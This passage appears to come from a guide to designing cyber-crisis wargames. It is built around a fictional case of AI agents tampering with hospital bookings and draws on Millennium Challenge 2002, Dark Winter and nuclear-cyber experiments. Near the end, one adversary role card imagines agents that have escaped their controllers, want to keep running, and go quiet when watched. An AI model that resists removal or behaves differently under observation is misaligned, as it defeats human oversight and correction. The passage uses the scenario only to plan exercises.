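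| Whether access continues | It ended yesterday, or it continues | Disconnection keeps the agents out only if they still have access, and a public statement might alert whoever controls them |
| What is known, and by whom | Only the supplier knows, or a newspaper has the story | The managers lose their choice of when to tell the public |
| Evidence of origin | Signs of a criminal gang, or no sign that anyone controls the agents | The police might ask for silence while they pursue a gang |
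| Reversibility | Hospitals can reconnect in an hour, or in a week | A director who would accept an hour on paper may refuse a week |
| Technical route | A stolen password, or a flaw in the software | Neither decision, if everything above stays the same |

The first six usually stay in a game about the aftermath, though not always for the same reason. Evidence of origin matters here mainly for the public statement. The hospital director will probably want the agents out of her theatre lists whoever sent them, so a game only about disconnecting them might not need that evidence. A different question can also put the intrusion route back in the game. If the ministry wanted to know whether the supplier would admit fault, it would matter a great deal that an employee had given away a password.

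Some details that fail the test are still worth keeping. Reddie and colleagues argue that designers have to trade realism against ease of analysis and player engagement, and that players who don't care about the outcome make careless decisions. In the hospital example, the surgeon has no bearing on who holds authority, but two patients missing from tomorrow's list are easier to care about than a database error.

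Other details can bias the players. Reddie and colleagues found that players of SIGNAL, a game about nuclear escalation with invented countries, treated the large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although neither was labeled that way. If the hospital briefing named the company that made the agents, some players would act on their opinion of the company. The designers should leave the name out unless the question is about that company.

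### When the route matters after all

The condition in the table's last row is doubtful, because in reality the agents' route in affects nearly everything in the rows above. If the agents used a stolen password, the records would point to one employee's account and the repair might take a day. If they arrived in a tampered software update, they might be running on the hospitals' own computers, where cutting the link to the supplier would not remove them, and the repair could take weeks. The route helps determine what evidence exists, whom it implicates and what will fix the problem. Designers who never think about it may write facts that could not all be true at once, and a player who knows about security will notice.

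In a related argument about nuclear command systems, Schneider (2026) says that a network's structure determines which cyber operations are feasible and how well they work, and that the existing literature has overlooked this. The point about structure holds in the hospital example. A single hospital's ability to protect itself by disconnecting depends on whether the 40 hospitals share one database or each keep their own copy, so that detail passes the test and belongs in the briefing.

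Designers can leave out how the agents got in and still give players the consequences. They can state what evidence the investigators hold and how confident they are in it, which other organisations are exposed, whether the way in is still open, what it would take to remove the agents, and how anyone would know they had gone. A security specialist then checks that at least one realistic kind of intrusion would produce all of these facts together. The specialist only has to answer yes or no, so the game's papers don't need to describe the intrusion route, and leaving it out is also safer.

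A real case shows how little the players would lose. In 2015 a Russian cyberattack cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for several hours. Curry explains that the attackers had also intended to destroy equipment and injure operators, but a programming mistake stopped them. Ministers playing through the next morning would need to know how many people had lost power, for how long, and that the attackers had meant to do worse, but not what the mistake was.

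According to Kollars and Schechter, simplified cyber tools also help players who are unsure of the technology feel able to take part, and make those who know it well less likely to argue with the scenario.

This doesn't cover everything the players might try. A player will eventually propose changing every password, and whether that works depends on how the agents got in. The control team can prepare by listing the obvious repairs and noting whether each one removes the agents, slows them down or does nothing.

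The approach fails when the players' job is to work out the route. Investigators who have to decide where to look next can't practise on a scenario with no trail to follow, so they need a technical exercise instead. A sponsor who wants to study both the managers and the route should commission two pieces of work. RAND did something similar with its games on defending the Baltic states, according to a 2017 article in War on the Rocks. The games helped identify which parts of the problem mattered most, and more detailed studies then supplied the technical analysis that wargames are poorly suited to.

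## Writing the starting conditions

A security specialist can check a game's facts against each other only if somebody has written them all down. Designers record them on a *state sheet*, which lists each starting condition, its value and which players know it. The US guidance *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (HSEEP, 2020) describes a similar document called "ground truth", which holds the scenario details that must stay the same during preparation and play. HSEEP lists ground truth as a document for all participants, but a state sheet has to stay with the control team because it includes facts that players should discover for themselves or never learn.

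The designers start with the details they have decided to keep and add whatever the control team will need to answer questions. They give each condition one value, even where the players will hear only a guess. For example, the supplier's managers may believe that reconnecting the hospitals takes two to four days, but the control team needs to know that it takes three. If the designers leave the value blank, one staff member may tell Monday's group "two days" and another may tell Tuesday's group "four", so the two groups will play under different conditions.

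Beside each value, the designers note who supplied it and the range that person would find believable. The sheet below is filled in for the hospital example. Both the figures and the supplier are fictional. In a real game, the third column would name a person or a document.

| Condition | Value | Who would supply it | Believable range | Who knows at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents can do | Read and change appointment lists and theatre bookings, but not medical records | The ministry, from its question | Reading lists only, to changing medical records | Everyone knows about the lists; only the supplier's managers know the records are safe |
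| Time since access began | Nine days | Security specialist | Hours to months | Everyone |
| Whether access continues | Yes, and the way in is still open | Designers | Ended or continuing | Everyone |
| Who set the agents running | A criminal gang | Designers | A gang, a state or nobody | Control team |
| Evidence of origin | A faint resemblance to the gang's earlier work | Security specialist | Nothing, to a public boast by the gang | Supplier's managers |
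| Damage so far | 31 altered bookings at six hospitals | Theatre manager | None to thousands | Control team |
| Copies of the bookings | One shared database, copied every midnight | Engineer at a scheduling company | Shared, or separate for each hospital | Supplier's managers |
| Time to disconnect | Ten minutes, for one hospital or all 40 | Engineer | Minutes to hours | Supplier's managers and hospital director |
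| Time to reconnect | Three days | Engineer | One hour to a week | Supplier's managers, as "two to four days" |
| Operations planned | 30 a day at each hospital | Theatre manager | 10 to 60 | Hospital director |
| Operations possible on paper | 60 per cent of those planned | Theatre manager | 30 to 80 per cent | Hospital director |
| Authority to order disconnection | The contracts don't mention it | Ministry lawyer | Silent, or open to two readings | Anyone who asks to see a contract |
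| Press interest | No journalist knows yet | Designers | None, to a story already in print | Control team |

The last column often matters as much as the values. The supplier's managers know that reconnection will take days, and the hospital director does not. The ministry would like to learn whether they tell her before the vote. Designers who borrow standard briefing slides can accidentally remove this difference in knowledge. For example, CISA's *CTEP Exercise Brief Slide Deck Template* (2020) includes the statement that all players receive information at the same time. That suits a discussion of a shared plan, but the designers of the hospital game should delete it.

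The designers then write the events leading up to play, working backwards from the sheet. On day one the agents get in. On day six they start changing bookings. On day eight a clerk at one hospital corrects a double booking and thinks nothing of it. On the morning of day nine an engineer at the supplier notices bookings changing while no staff are logged in, and by noon the managers are in a meeting. This history explains why nobody acted sooner, which a sceptical player will ask first.

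The scenario also has to give people and states believable reasons for what they do, or players will supply their own. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a rival state stirs up an uprising in a border region and then takes over the region. Many teams' plans focused on the region's port, although the researchers had mentioned it only in the players' booklets. Schneider and colleagues noticed this especially among American players, who couldn't see why a state would go to war over a region without a strategic asset.

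Outside experts should challenge the sheet before anyone writes a briefing. HSEEP's planners discuss assumptions at their first meeting, identify experts to vet the scenario at the next, and make no major changes at or after the final one. For the hospital example, the designers might ask a theatre manager, an engineer from a real scheduling company and a security specialist, none of whom will play. It helps to ask each expert for a value before showing them the designers' own, since people tend to move towards a number they have just seen. If two theatre managers say 40 and 75 per cent for operations on paper, the designers shouldn't hide that wide range by averaging.

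### How one number can drive a result

Two numbers on the sheet largely determine how harmful disconnection looks: the share of operations the hospitals can do on paper and the time before they reconnect. The 40 hospitals plan 1,200 operations a day. If they can do 60 per cent on paper, they postpone 480 a day, or 1,440 over the three days before they reconnect. With 30 per cent on paper and a week's wait, they postpone 5,880. With 80 per cent and an hour's wait, they postpone 240, even if that hour disrupts the whole day's operations. All these values are within the experts' ranges, but a group that expects to postpone 240 operations will probably disconnect, while one that expects to postpone nearly 6,000 may well not.

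If the designers chose the high figures and then reported that managers are reluctant to disconnect, that would be a *built-in result*, a finding that follows from the designers' stipulations and not from the players' actions.

Dark Winter, an exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States, had this problem on a much larger scale. In June 2001, former senior officials played the National Security Council over two days. The designers assumed that the attackers had infected 3,000 people and that each case would infect ten more. Three further rounds of infection then produce

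$$3{,}000 \times 10^3 = 3{,}000{,}000$$

cases, and the players received a worst-case projection of that size, with a million deaths.

In *Transmission potential of smallpox in contemporary populations*, Gani and Leach (2001) used historical outbreaks to estimate that each case would infect between 3.5 and 6 others in a modern population. The same calculation with their figures gives about 130,000 to 650,000 cases. It multiplies by the infection rate three times, so halving the rate cuts the total to an eighth.

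O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, who helped create the exercise, defended the rate in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (2002). They had drawn it from outbreaks caused by imported smallpox in Europe between 1958 and 1973. They argued that few Americans were still immune, that doctors would recognise the disease late, and that a lower rate would have been irresponsibly optimistic. Their argument is reasonable for the first round of infection, before anybody knows what is happening, but much weaker for the later rounds, when doctors would be isolating patients and vaccinating their contacts.

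Some findings of Dark Winter depend more than others on how fast the disease spreads. Whether the players' 12 million doses of vaccine were far too few depends heavily on that speed. The players also argued over whether state or federal officials were in charge, and they might have done so with a tenth of the cases.

Designers can look for this problem before anyone plays by recalculating the consequences at both ends of each range, as in the hospital sum. Where the results differ widely, the best remedy is to run the game at more than one value. An easier one is to ask players afterwards what they would have done if the number had been different. Schneider and colleagues did this with the strength of the rival state, which they had kept equal to the players' own. At least 40 per cent of respondents said they would have used cyber operations more against a stronger rival, and at least 40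 per cent said the same about a weaker one. Such answers are only guesses about one's own behaviour, but they can show which condition to test in separate runs.

### Getting players to accept the premise

American exercise planners deal with doubts about the premise in a standard passage called "assumptions and artificialities". The Oregon Office of Emergency Management's *Exercise Plan*, a template for local organisers, has a typical version. Assumptions are the facts that hold before play begins, such as that the scenario "is plausible, and events occur as they are presented". Artificialities are the ways the exercise differs from real life, such as a rule that players may contact only the organisations taking part. Participants are asked to accept that every exercise has both and not to let them spoil their participation.

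In the hospital game, the nine days of access would be an assumption. The artificialities would include the 40 minutes that stand for an afternoon and the rule that players can't call their real colleagues.

The passage is useful because it gives a facilitator something to point to when an argument starts. But calling a scenario plausible does not make it plausible, and the same template later warns players that parts of the scenario may seem implausible. It would be more honest to ask players to act as if the intrusion had happened, however likely they think it is. The facilitator can add one sentence on why the designers chose the scenario and name the experts who checked the facts.

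Some objections will be correct, though, and the control team needs to hear them. In Oregon's template, players raise objections after play, in a debrief of at most 30 minutes and on a feedback form. By then the players know how the exercise went and may have forgotten what bothered them in the first ten minutes.

The designers of the hospital game could instead give each player a pad of objection slips. A player who doubts a fact writes down the time, the fact and what they would have done if it were different, then hands over the slip and plays on. The hospital director might write, "14:20. We print tomorrow's theatre list every evening. I'd work from that and disconnect now." A member of the control team reads each slip immediately but stops play only if two facts contradict each other.

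The last part of the slip is the most valuable, because it shows which complaints affect a decision. After the final run, the designers compare slips across groups. If hospital directors in four of six groups say they print the theatre list, the sheet is probably wrong and the findings on disconnection are in doubt. A hospital director's objection about theatre lists deserves more weight than a security engineer's.

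### Leg-ups and white cards

Banks and armed forces run cyber exercises in which someone grants an attacker access or declares that an attack has worked. The rules of these exercises are a useful guide to what a wargame designer can fairly stipulate.

The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out how hired testers imitate real attackers against the live systems of banks and other financial firms. Unlike real attackers, who may have months to prepare, the testers must obey the law and finish within a fixed number of weeks. If they run out of time or the firm keeps them out, the firm can give them a *leg-up*, such as access to its internal network, so that the test can move on to the next target.

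The testers set out in advance which leg-ups they may need and by when. The test manager and the few people at the firm who know about the test must approve each leg-up, and somebody must log it. The firm should not hand over the final targets themselves or switch off its security controls. The ECB also says that any extra information the firm supplies should be something an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and fewer ethical limits.

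In US military exercises, a *white card* is a written notice from the exercise staff that something has happened, such as a headquarters losing its email. It replaces the attack with its stated effect, so nobody touches the network. This differs from a leg-up, which lets a real test continue from a later point. The opening briefing in the hospital game serves as a white card.

The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) has criticised exercises that leave out the realistic effects of cyberattacks, and its criticism applies to many uses of white cards. In the exercises covered by DOT&E's *FY14 Cybersecurity*, the organisers mostly let the opposing force break in and copy information but not disrupt anything. DOT&E understood why, since these were working military networks, but warned that people in training might get "a false sense of security" and that operators and network defenders missed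 the chance to detect an attack and respond to it. A year later, DOT&E's *FY15 Cybersecurity* explained that the organisers limited attacks because they feared these would distract from their other training objectives or even make them impossible to meet. As a result, DOT&E had little data on how far the effects of an attack would spread or how long they would last. In a later report, it called for every major exercise to include an objective of fighting through a cyberattack.

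Starting after the intrusion is compatible with most of this. DOT&E found that defenders detected few of the opposing force's activities, and it endorsed Microsoft's practice of assuming that attackers are already inside every system. The officials object to an attack without consequences. If the hospital players learned of the agents' access but every theatre list stayed correct, they might conclude that such an intrusion is harmless. The two missing patients prevent that conclusion, as would a rule that the control team reports some effect of the intrusion every turn.

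The complaint about detection is harder to answer, because a game that tells players about the intrusion can't test whether the supplier would have noticed it. Stipulating that the attacker has access also hides defensive successes. In the 2014 exercise Turbo Challenge, skilled defenders and careful users at US Transportation Command stopped the opposing force from affecting its missions, which DOT&E called one of the few times a command had managed this. If the staff had announced that the attack had worked, the exercise wouldn't have shown that the command could stop it.

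The ban on handing over the final target carries over well to wargames. The designers may give the agents access to the bookings, but they should not fix the outcome that the ministry wants to study, for example by writing into the scenario that the hospitals ignored the supplier's warning. The log is also worth copying. If the control team has to invent a fact during a run, it should record it and give the same answer to every later group.

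### *Hacking Nuclear Stability*: conditions as an experiment

Designers who can't decide between two values for a condition can give different groups different values and compare what the groups do. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, which had 580 players, shows that this method can reveal a lot but takes many people.

Each team of four to six people governed the invented "Our State" for about three hours. In the first scenario, "Other State" announces that it has taken over the disputed border region. In the second, it invades and mobilises its nuclear forces. For each scenario, the team wrote a plan, choosing from 16 kinds of action, and then every player filled in a survey. There was no opposing team, and the first plan had no effect on the second scenario, so every team in the same condition faced the same situation, as in a Day After exercise.

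Two cards told each team which of the four conditions it was in. One said whether the team had an *exploit*, a way to attack Other State's nuclear control systems, and the other said whether its own systems had a *vulnerability*. The cards described the two attacks in almost identical words. Each had a "high probability of success" and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Schneider and colleagues admit that such a powerful attack is unlikely in reality. They chose it because earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely change behaviour. If even this attack had made no difference, they could have concluded that weaker ones wouldn't either.

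| Share of teams that... | Exploit and vulnerability | Exploit only | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 38% | 41% | 28% | 28% |
| used nuclear weapons, first scenario | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| used their exploit, second scenario | 92% | 82% | Had none | Had none |
| used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 11% | 21% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers were testing three predictions. The first was that fear of losing control of one's weapons leads to a first strike. It failed, since no team with only a vulnerability used its nuclear weapons. Of the players on those teams, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said that the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. This fits the second prediction, that uncertainty makes people cautious. The behaviour of teams with an exploit supports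 the third, that misplaced confidence causes the trouble.

The evidence is uneven, however. In the second scenario, about eight of the 50 teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons, compared with none of the 47 without one. A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. But the gap between 21 and 11 per cent amounts to only two teams. The difference in alerts in the first scenario is also weak evidence, since a gap that large between groups of 57 and 58 teams would arise by chance about one time in six.

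The finding about attacks on the rival's nuclear arsenal needs similar care. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned such an attack. Twenty proposed using only the cyber exploit, 19 combined it with other means such as air strikes, and four used only other means. The researchers counted a cyberattack on the arsenal's control systems as an attack on the arsenal, so the first 20 plans partly reflect what was written on the cards. The 19 combined plans are more worrying because they added physical force.

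It is also debatable whether the players were *over*confident. The researchers had told them that the exploit would probably work, so they weren't wrong to believe it. There is better evidence that players took the exploit more seriously than a vulnerability described in nearly the same words. Many teams planned to repair the vulnerability, although their card said it was unclear how. In the second scenario, just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway.

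These teams understood their briefing but didn't stick to it. In an online session, 97.5 per cent of players answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73 per cent of people who only read it in a survey. Designers therefore can't assume that players will act on a condition just because it was on a card. In the hospital game, a notetaker should ask every player after the first turn whether the agents still have access, and check whether the group's decision makes sense if they do.

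The study has other limits. Of the players, 71 per cent were American, 15 per cent called themselves cyber experts and 16 per cent nuclear experts. The researchers leave the question of whether experts decide differently to later work. Every team also played the scenarios in the same order, so practice, as well as the invasion, could partly explain the much greater use of force in the second. The two states were also equally strong, unlike most real rivals.

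### A two-by-two version of the hospital game

The ministry could use the same method to find out whether its agreement with suppliers needs different rules for different intrusions. The two conditions that seem most likely to matter are how good the evidence of origin is and whether the agents still have access. Combining them produces four versions of the briefing.

| | Access has ended | Access continues |
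|---|---|---|
| **Weak evidence** | The investigators removed the agents last night. They see a faint resemblance to a gang's earlier work. | The agents changed more bookings this morning. The investigators see a faint resemblance to a gang's earlier work. |
| **Strong evidence** | The investigators removed the agents last night. They and the police are confident that a gang was responsible. | The agents changed more bookings this morning. The investigators and the police are confident that a gang is responsible. |

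Everything else on the state sheet stays the same, except that the note saying the way in is still open has to change when access has ended. The surgeon's missing patients fit all four versions, because the agents could have removed them two days earlier. The notetaker records whether the group disconnects the hospitals in the first turn, who gives the order, and whether anyone makes a public statement. Only the first turn is strictly comparable across groups, because after that each group faces the consequences of its own choices.

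*Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) says that the organisers of such an experiment must assign players to versions at random, repeat each version under identical conditions, and change one condition at a time so that they know what caused a difference. A two-by-two design changes two conditions, but balances them. Half the runs with continuing access have weak evidence and half have strong, and the same is true of the runs in which access has ended. The effect of the evidence therefore cancels out when the designers compare the runs with continuing access to those in which it has ended.

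This makes the design economical, because every run counts towards both comparisons. Dropping one of the conditions would save no runs at all. For a yes-or-no decision such as disconnecting, the number of runs needed in each half is roughly

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the shares of groups expected to disconnect in each half. The figure 7.85 comes from two common conventions: a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and an 80 per cent chance of catching one that is. The unit is the group and not the player, because six people who have argued for 40 minutes produce one decision.

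| Difference the ministry wants to detect | Runs per version | Total runs | Players, at six a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% disconnect if access continues, 40% if it has ended | 10 | 40 | 240 |
| 70% and 50% | 46 | 184 | 1,104 |
| 80% and 40% when evidence is weak, but 60% either way when it is strong | 44 | 176 | 1,056 |

The last row covers whether one condition changes the effect of the other. Testing this requires more teams because the designers have to compare individual versions instead of halves of the sample. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, with 23 to 30 teams for each combination of cards, could detect large effects but would have missed many moderate ones.

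Even the row with the fewest participants requires 40 hospital directors, 40 ministry officials and 160 managers. The organisers could run all four versions at once in separate rooms on each of ten days, assigning the people in each profession to rooms at random. That would keep a news story about a real cyberattack, or a group of unusually cautious directors, from affecting only one version.

Many sponsors can afford perhaps eight runs, two of each version, with 48 players. That is too few to establish that continuing access makes groups disconnect, but running each version twice lets the ministry see whether two groups with the same briefing behave alike. The teams of June 1995 all read the same papers and still disagreed. If two groups given the same version disagree just as sharply, the ministry should not read much into a difference between versions. It can still use what the groups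 argued about to decide which condition is worth the cost of 40 runs.

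## Choosing who plays the adversary and what they may do

Once the players in the hospital game vote to disconnect, somebody has to decide how the agents respond. The designers can script the response in advance, let the control team improvise it, or assign a person whose only job is to play the agents.

With a fixed script, every group faces the same adversary moves, so it works well for comparing briefings. It also suits basic training. Fight Club International, which uses computer games for military training, considers a scripted opponent useful when time is short and players are learning standard tactics. But a script can't show the ministry how an opponent would exploit its draft agreement, because the script is finished before the players make any decisions.

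A control team that improvises the adversary's moves can react to what the players do, and nobody has to recruit an extra player. If the managers disconnect six hospitals, the staff can have the agents attack the other 34. But the staff have heard everything the players said, want to finish on time, and often decide whether a hostile move succeeds. They can easily make the agents cleverer when a group is finding the game easy and gentler when it is struggling. These adjustments may help the players learn, but they make the game poor evidence that a plan works.

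A human adversary player sees only what the adversary could see and tries to achieve the adversary's aim. Marine Corps University's *5-33 Red Cell* says the US Marine Corps calls a group of such players a red cell and expects it to present a "thinking" enemy that reacts to friendly forces. In the hospital game, this player might notice that giving 40 hospitals an hour's warning also alerts the agents, who can watch the staff rearranging their bookings. A drawback is that no two runs are alike, which is partly why RAND's researchers rejected a live opponent for the first Day After exercises.

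A mixture would suit the hospital game best. A script would control the agents in the first turn, so that the ministry can compare the groups' first decisions, and a human player would take over from the second turn.

### Mirror-imaging

Whoever controls the adversary is liable to *mirror-imaging*, assuming that the opponent thinks as we do. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a huge American military exercise against an invented enemy, the control staff assumed that once American forces had destroyed the enemy's communications hubs, its commanders would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which the Americans could intercept. Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who played the enemy commander, had planned for this. He sent sensitive messages by courier, had control towers signal to aircraft with lights, and gave his officers broad orders that they could carry out without calling him. He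 writes in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) that it took detailed briefings to make the staff see their mistake.

One remedy is to use specialists. CIMSEC's *Being "Red"* describes the naval intelligence staff who played the Soviet side at the US Naval War College. They did much of the work before the players arrived, building up the opposing forces and repeatedly revising the scenarios. Even so, complete accuracy was never possible, according to the article.

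### Millennium Challenge 2002

Knowing the opponent is of little use to an adversary player who isn't free to act on that knowledge. A sponsor who has an idea to prove or a timetable to keep may want the adversary to lose. An audience or a reputation for cunning can instead push the player to put on a spectacular performance.

Both pressures were present in Millennium Challenge. The US Joint Forces Command ran it in July and August 2002 to test new ways of fighting, with 13,500 service members and a budget of $250 million. In *Millennium Challenge*, Zenko (2015) counts 350 people on the American team and 90 on the enemy's. General Kernan, who headed the command, had personally chosen Van Riper and announced beforehand that the enemy could win.

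Van Riper had received an ultimatum that his side couldn't accept, so he struck first, with missiles and speedboats full of explosives. By Zenko's account, he sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes. Kernan then told the control team to refloat the fleet.

The Pentagon released part of Van Riper's report in 2024, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024). Van Riper writes that the control team counted only four ships as destroyed because it based the losses on what the Americans needed to continue. From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed him and sent guidance straight to his chief of staff. The staff had enemy air defences switch on their radars so that the Americans could find and destroy them, and scripted the surrender of two islands. When the Americans couldn't locate the enemy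 commander, the staff scripted his whereabouts every day until a raid killed him on the planned date. War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* adds that the enemy team lost capabilities each time the control team restored the American force. The control team had promised to mention the earlier results in the analysis, but didn't.

Kernan gave the organisers' side at a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said the landings couldn't wait because the experiment was tied to live troops, whose transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. He also blamed the sinking on the simulation. The real ships had to keep to fixed lanes near the coast, and the simulation moved the virtual fleet to match them. This suddenly put ships that would normally have stayed over the horizon within sight of the enemy. The staff had also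 switched off some of the virtual ships' defences because they kept firing at civilian traffic. Kernan denied that anybody had decided the results in advance, but wished he had never used the words "free play".

Much of this is convincing. The sinking is weak evidence about what would happen to a real fleet, and it made sense to restart an exercise for which thousands of troops were waiting. Van Riper was not a neutral opponent either, since Zenko says that he distrusted the new ideas and set out to win in order to expose them. But the fighting after 29 July did not test those ideas, because the enemy could no longer respond to them. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, which Zenko quotes, says that free play "was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", yet its summary presents the exercise as the most realistic assessment of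 the ideas so far.

The dispute over chemical weapons shows most clearly that the reason given for restricting the adversary affects what people conclude from the game. Van Riper intended to use a nerve agent if the Americans invaded the mainland. He reports that the exercise director refused because this didn't fit the "persona" of the commander he was playing. Kernan told reporters that the troops had no time to wait for the chemicals to clear. Someone who heard only the director's reason would conclude that such an enemy wouldn't use chemical weapons, while someone who heard only Kernan's would conclude that the aircraft were needed elsewhere.

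A control team should therefore log every move it refuses and whether the adversary wouldn't make it, couldn't make it, or could make it but not within this game's limits. Downes-Martin (2014), in *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, tells game directors to record any change that senior people force on a game during play, along with its likely effects. He once watched such a change deprive the sponsor of critical information and make the results from before and after it impossible to compare. *Six Rules for Wargaming* goes further, saying that people should never run a game that tests their own idea. In the hospital example, that rule would keep the people who wrote the ministry's draft agreement off the control team.

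### What role-players can predict

An adversary player's freedom is worth protecting only if the player behaves something like the real opponent. Green (2002) tested this in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, using six real disputes, most of them disguised. Each participant read a description of a dispute and a list of possible decisions. In one set of trials, 290 people chose the decision they thought most likely. Twenty-one game theorists did the same by email, with no time limit. Another 933 people, mostly students, each took one role, met the other parties and argued the dispute in character, often for up to an hour. Green counted the decision each role-playing group reached as its forecast.

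The role-players matched the real decision 64 per cent of the time, the game theorists 37 per cent and the people using unaided judgement 28 per cent. Guessing would have scored 27 per cent. Armstrong, in *Assessing Game Theory*, remarked that forecasting studies seldom find such large improvements, but he was not a neutral judge, because he had supplied the data for four of the six disputes. Other commentators suggested that game theorists might do better on different kinds of conflict. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replied that the criticisms did not overturn his conclusion, and said it would be valuable for game theory's advocates to repeat the study.

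He then added three disputes of kinds that game theorists had themselves written about. He also dropped one of the original six, about the board of a drug company, because it involved no interaction with an opposing party. It was the only dispute on which game theorists had beaten role-players, by 84 per cent to 76. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, gives these results for the remaining eight:

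| Dispute | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists and a government over financial support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players and team owners over pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Managers over investment in a steel plant | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
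| An employee and her manager over a pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria over river water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses and hospital management over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The role-players beat the game theorists on all eight disputes. If the methods were equally good, that would happen about once in 256 tries. The role-players' most common decision was right in seven of the disputes, compared with three for the game theorists. But a single role-play was wrong 38 per cent of the time, so designers shouldn't rely on what one adversary player does in one run.

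Green acknowledges that eight disputes is a small sample and that there is no evidence the game theorists built formal models. The researchers also drew up most of the lists of decisions after the disputes had ended. That made the task easier than in the hospital game, where nobody can give the adversary player a list that is sure to include what a real gang would do.

Forecasts seem to be more accurate when people act out a dispute together than when they only think about each party's position. *Role Thinking* reports on 27 naval postgraduates and 103 younger students who were asked only to think about how each party saw its situation. Their forecasts for nine disputes were right 31 and 33 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. Groups of novices who acted out the same disputes were right 60 per cent of the time. Somebody writing a script for the agents is in much the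 same position as the students who only thought about the disputes. Expertise may not help the scriptwriter either, because Green found in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* that experts' unaided forecasts were little better than novices'. A security specialist can tell the designers what the agents could do, but may not predict well what a gang would decide.

Sponsors don't always believe what role-players show them. Before a change in New Zealand's electricity market, Contact Energy had its executives play the managers of competing generators. The executives' behaviour in the role-play clashed so badly with their own beliefs about the market that they ignored the result. A manager later told Green that the role-play had predicted what happened, and that the company was worse off for ignoring it.

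### From human opponents to an AI

Green's role-players had a good deal in common with the people they were imitating. For example, a student playing a nurse can resent a low pay offer just as a real nurse can. His results should therefore carry over reasonably well to a gang that directs AI agents, because people still set the price and can still lose their nerve. Even for such a gang, the results need some caution because none of the disputes he studied involved a hidden intruder.

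The results carry over poorly to an AI with aims of its own. It may not tire, take offence or fear prison, but a human player will tend to give it those feelings without noticing. Specialists can't correct for this as naval intelligence staff could for the Soviet navy, which they had studied for years. Game theorists would also struggle, because nobody knows what a rogue AI would want. When they did so well on the drug company, whose board pursued its own interests without facing an opponent, they had a fair idea of what the board wanted.

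A human player's choices for such an AI are best treated as possibilities to prepare for, not as forecasts. An AI model could take the role instead, though its accuracy would need testing too. A person can't act at 40 hospitals in the same minute, as AI agents can, so the player should give a single order and let the control team apply it everywhere.

The state sheet for the hospital game records that a gang started the agents, but not who directs them now. The designers need to add this, because it affects most of what the players might try. If the gang is still in charge, the police can threaten it, the supplier can pay it, and it can call the agents off. If the agents are *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue aims their makers didn't intend, threats and payments may achieve nothing, because the gang might be unable to stop the agents even if it sincerely promises to.

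Two people can play this situation, one as the gang and one as the agents. In Millennium Challenge, which had a similar arrangement, Van Riper hid details of his plans from the ambassador playing the leader of his side's country, and later learned that the ambassador had been hiding his real aims too.

### A role card for the agents

RAND gave the agents in Robot Insurgency no voice and no known goals, but a live player needs a goal. Designers can state it on a *role card*, a page of instructions for the adversary player that the other players never see. The following card is for a gang that still controls its agents.

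| Heading | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Aim | Get the supplier to pay before the public learns of the intrusion |
| Knowledge | The appointment lists and theatre bookings of every connected hospital, and the news. Nothing the players say in private |
| Permitted kinds of effect | Make bookings wrong, missing or correct again. Make a change obvious or hard to notice. Send anyone a message. Do nothing |
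| Limits | Two effects a turn. No effect on medical records or on bookings at a disconnected hospital. The control team decides what happens to patients |
| What would make it stop | Payment, or a belief that the police are about to identify the gang |

Without the last row, the players could never satisfy or frighten the adversary, so only disconnection could work. The ministry might then report that disconnection works best, although the game's design had ruled out every other option.

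The adversary player states every action as an intended effect, with a place and a time, such as "by tomorrow morning, three hospitals each have two operations booked into the same theatre". The player doesn't explain how the agents would do this, and the control team doesn't ask. If anyone doubts that an effect is possible, the security specialist answers yes or no.

The player also writes a sentence on how each action serves the aim. This discourages showing off. A player with an audience and 40 minutes to fill will want something dramatic to happen, even when the gang they are playing has every reason to keep quiet because it expects its money the next day.

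Van Riper and the exercise director both appealed to the enemy commander's persona but drew opposite conclusions from it about chemical weapons. The designers should therefore go through the card with the player before the first run, ask what extreme actions the player might want to take, and write down what they agree on.

### Using several cards

Since nobody knows what a real intruder would want, the designers should write several cards with different aims and use each in separate runs.

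| Card | Aim | What would make it stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ransom | The gang directs the agents and wants the supplier to pay before the public finds out | Payment, or fear of the police |
| Waiting list | The gang sold earlier operations to 50 patients, then lost control of the agents, which keep moving those patients up the lists | All 50 have had their operations |
| Survival | The agents have escaped the gang's control and want to keep running. They alter bookings to learn who notices | Only removal, though they go quiet when they think someone is watching |

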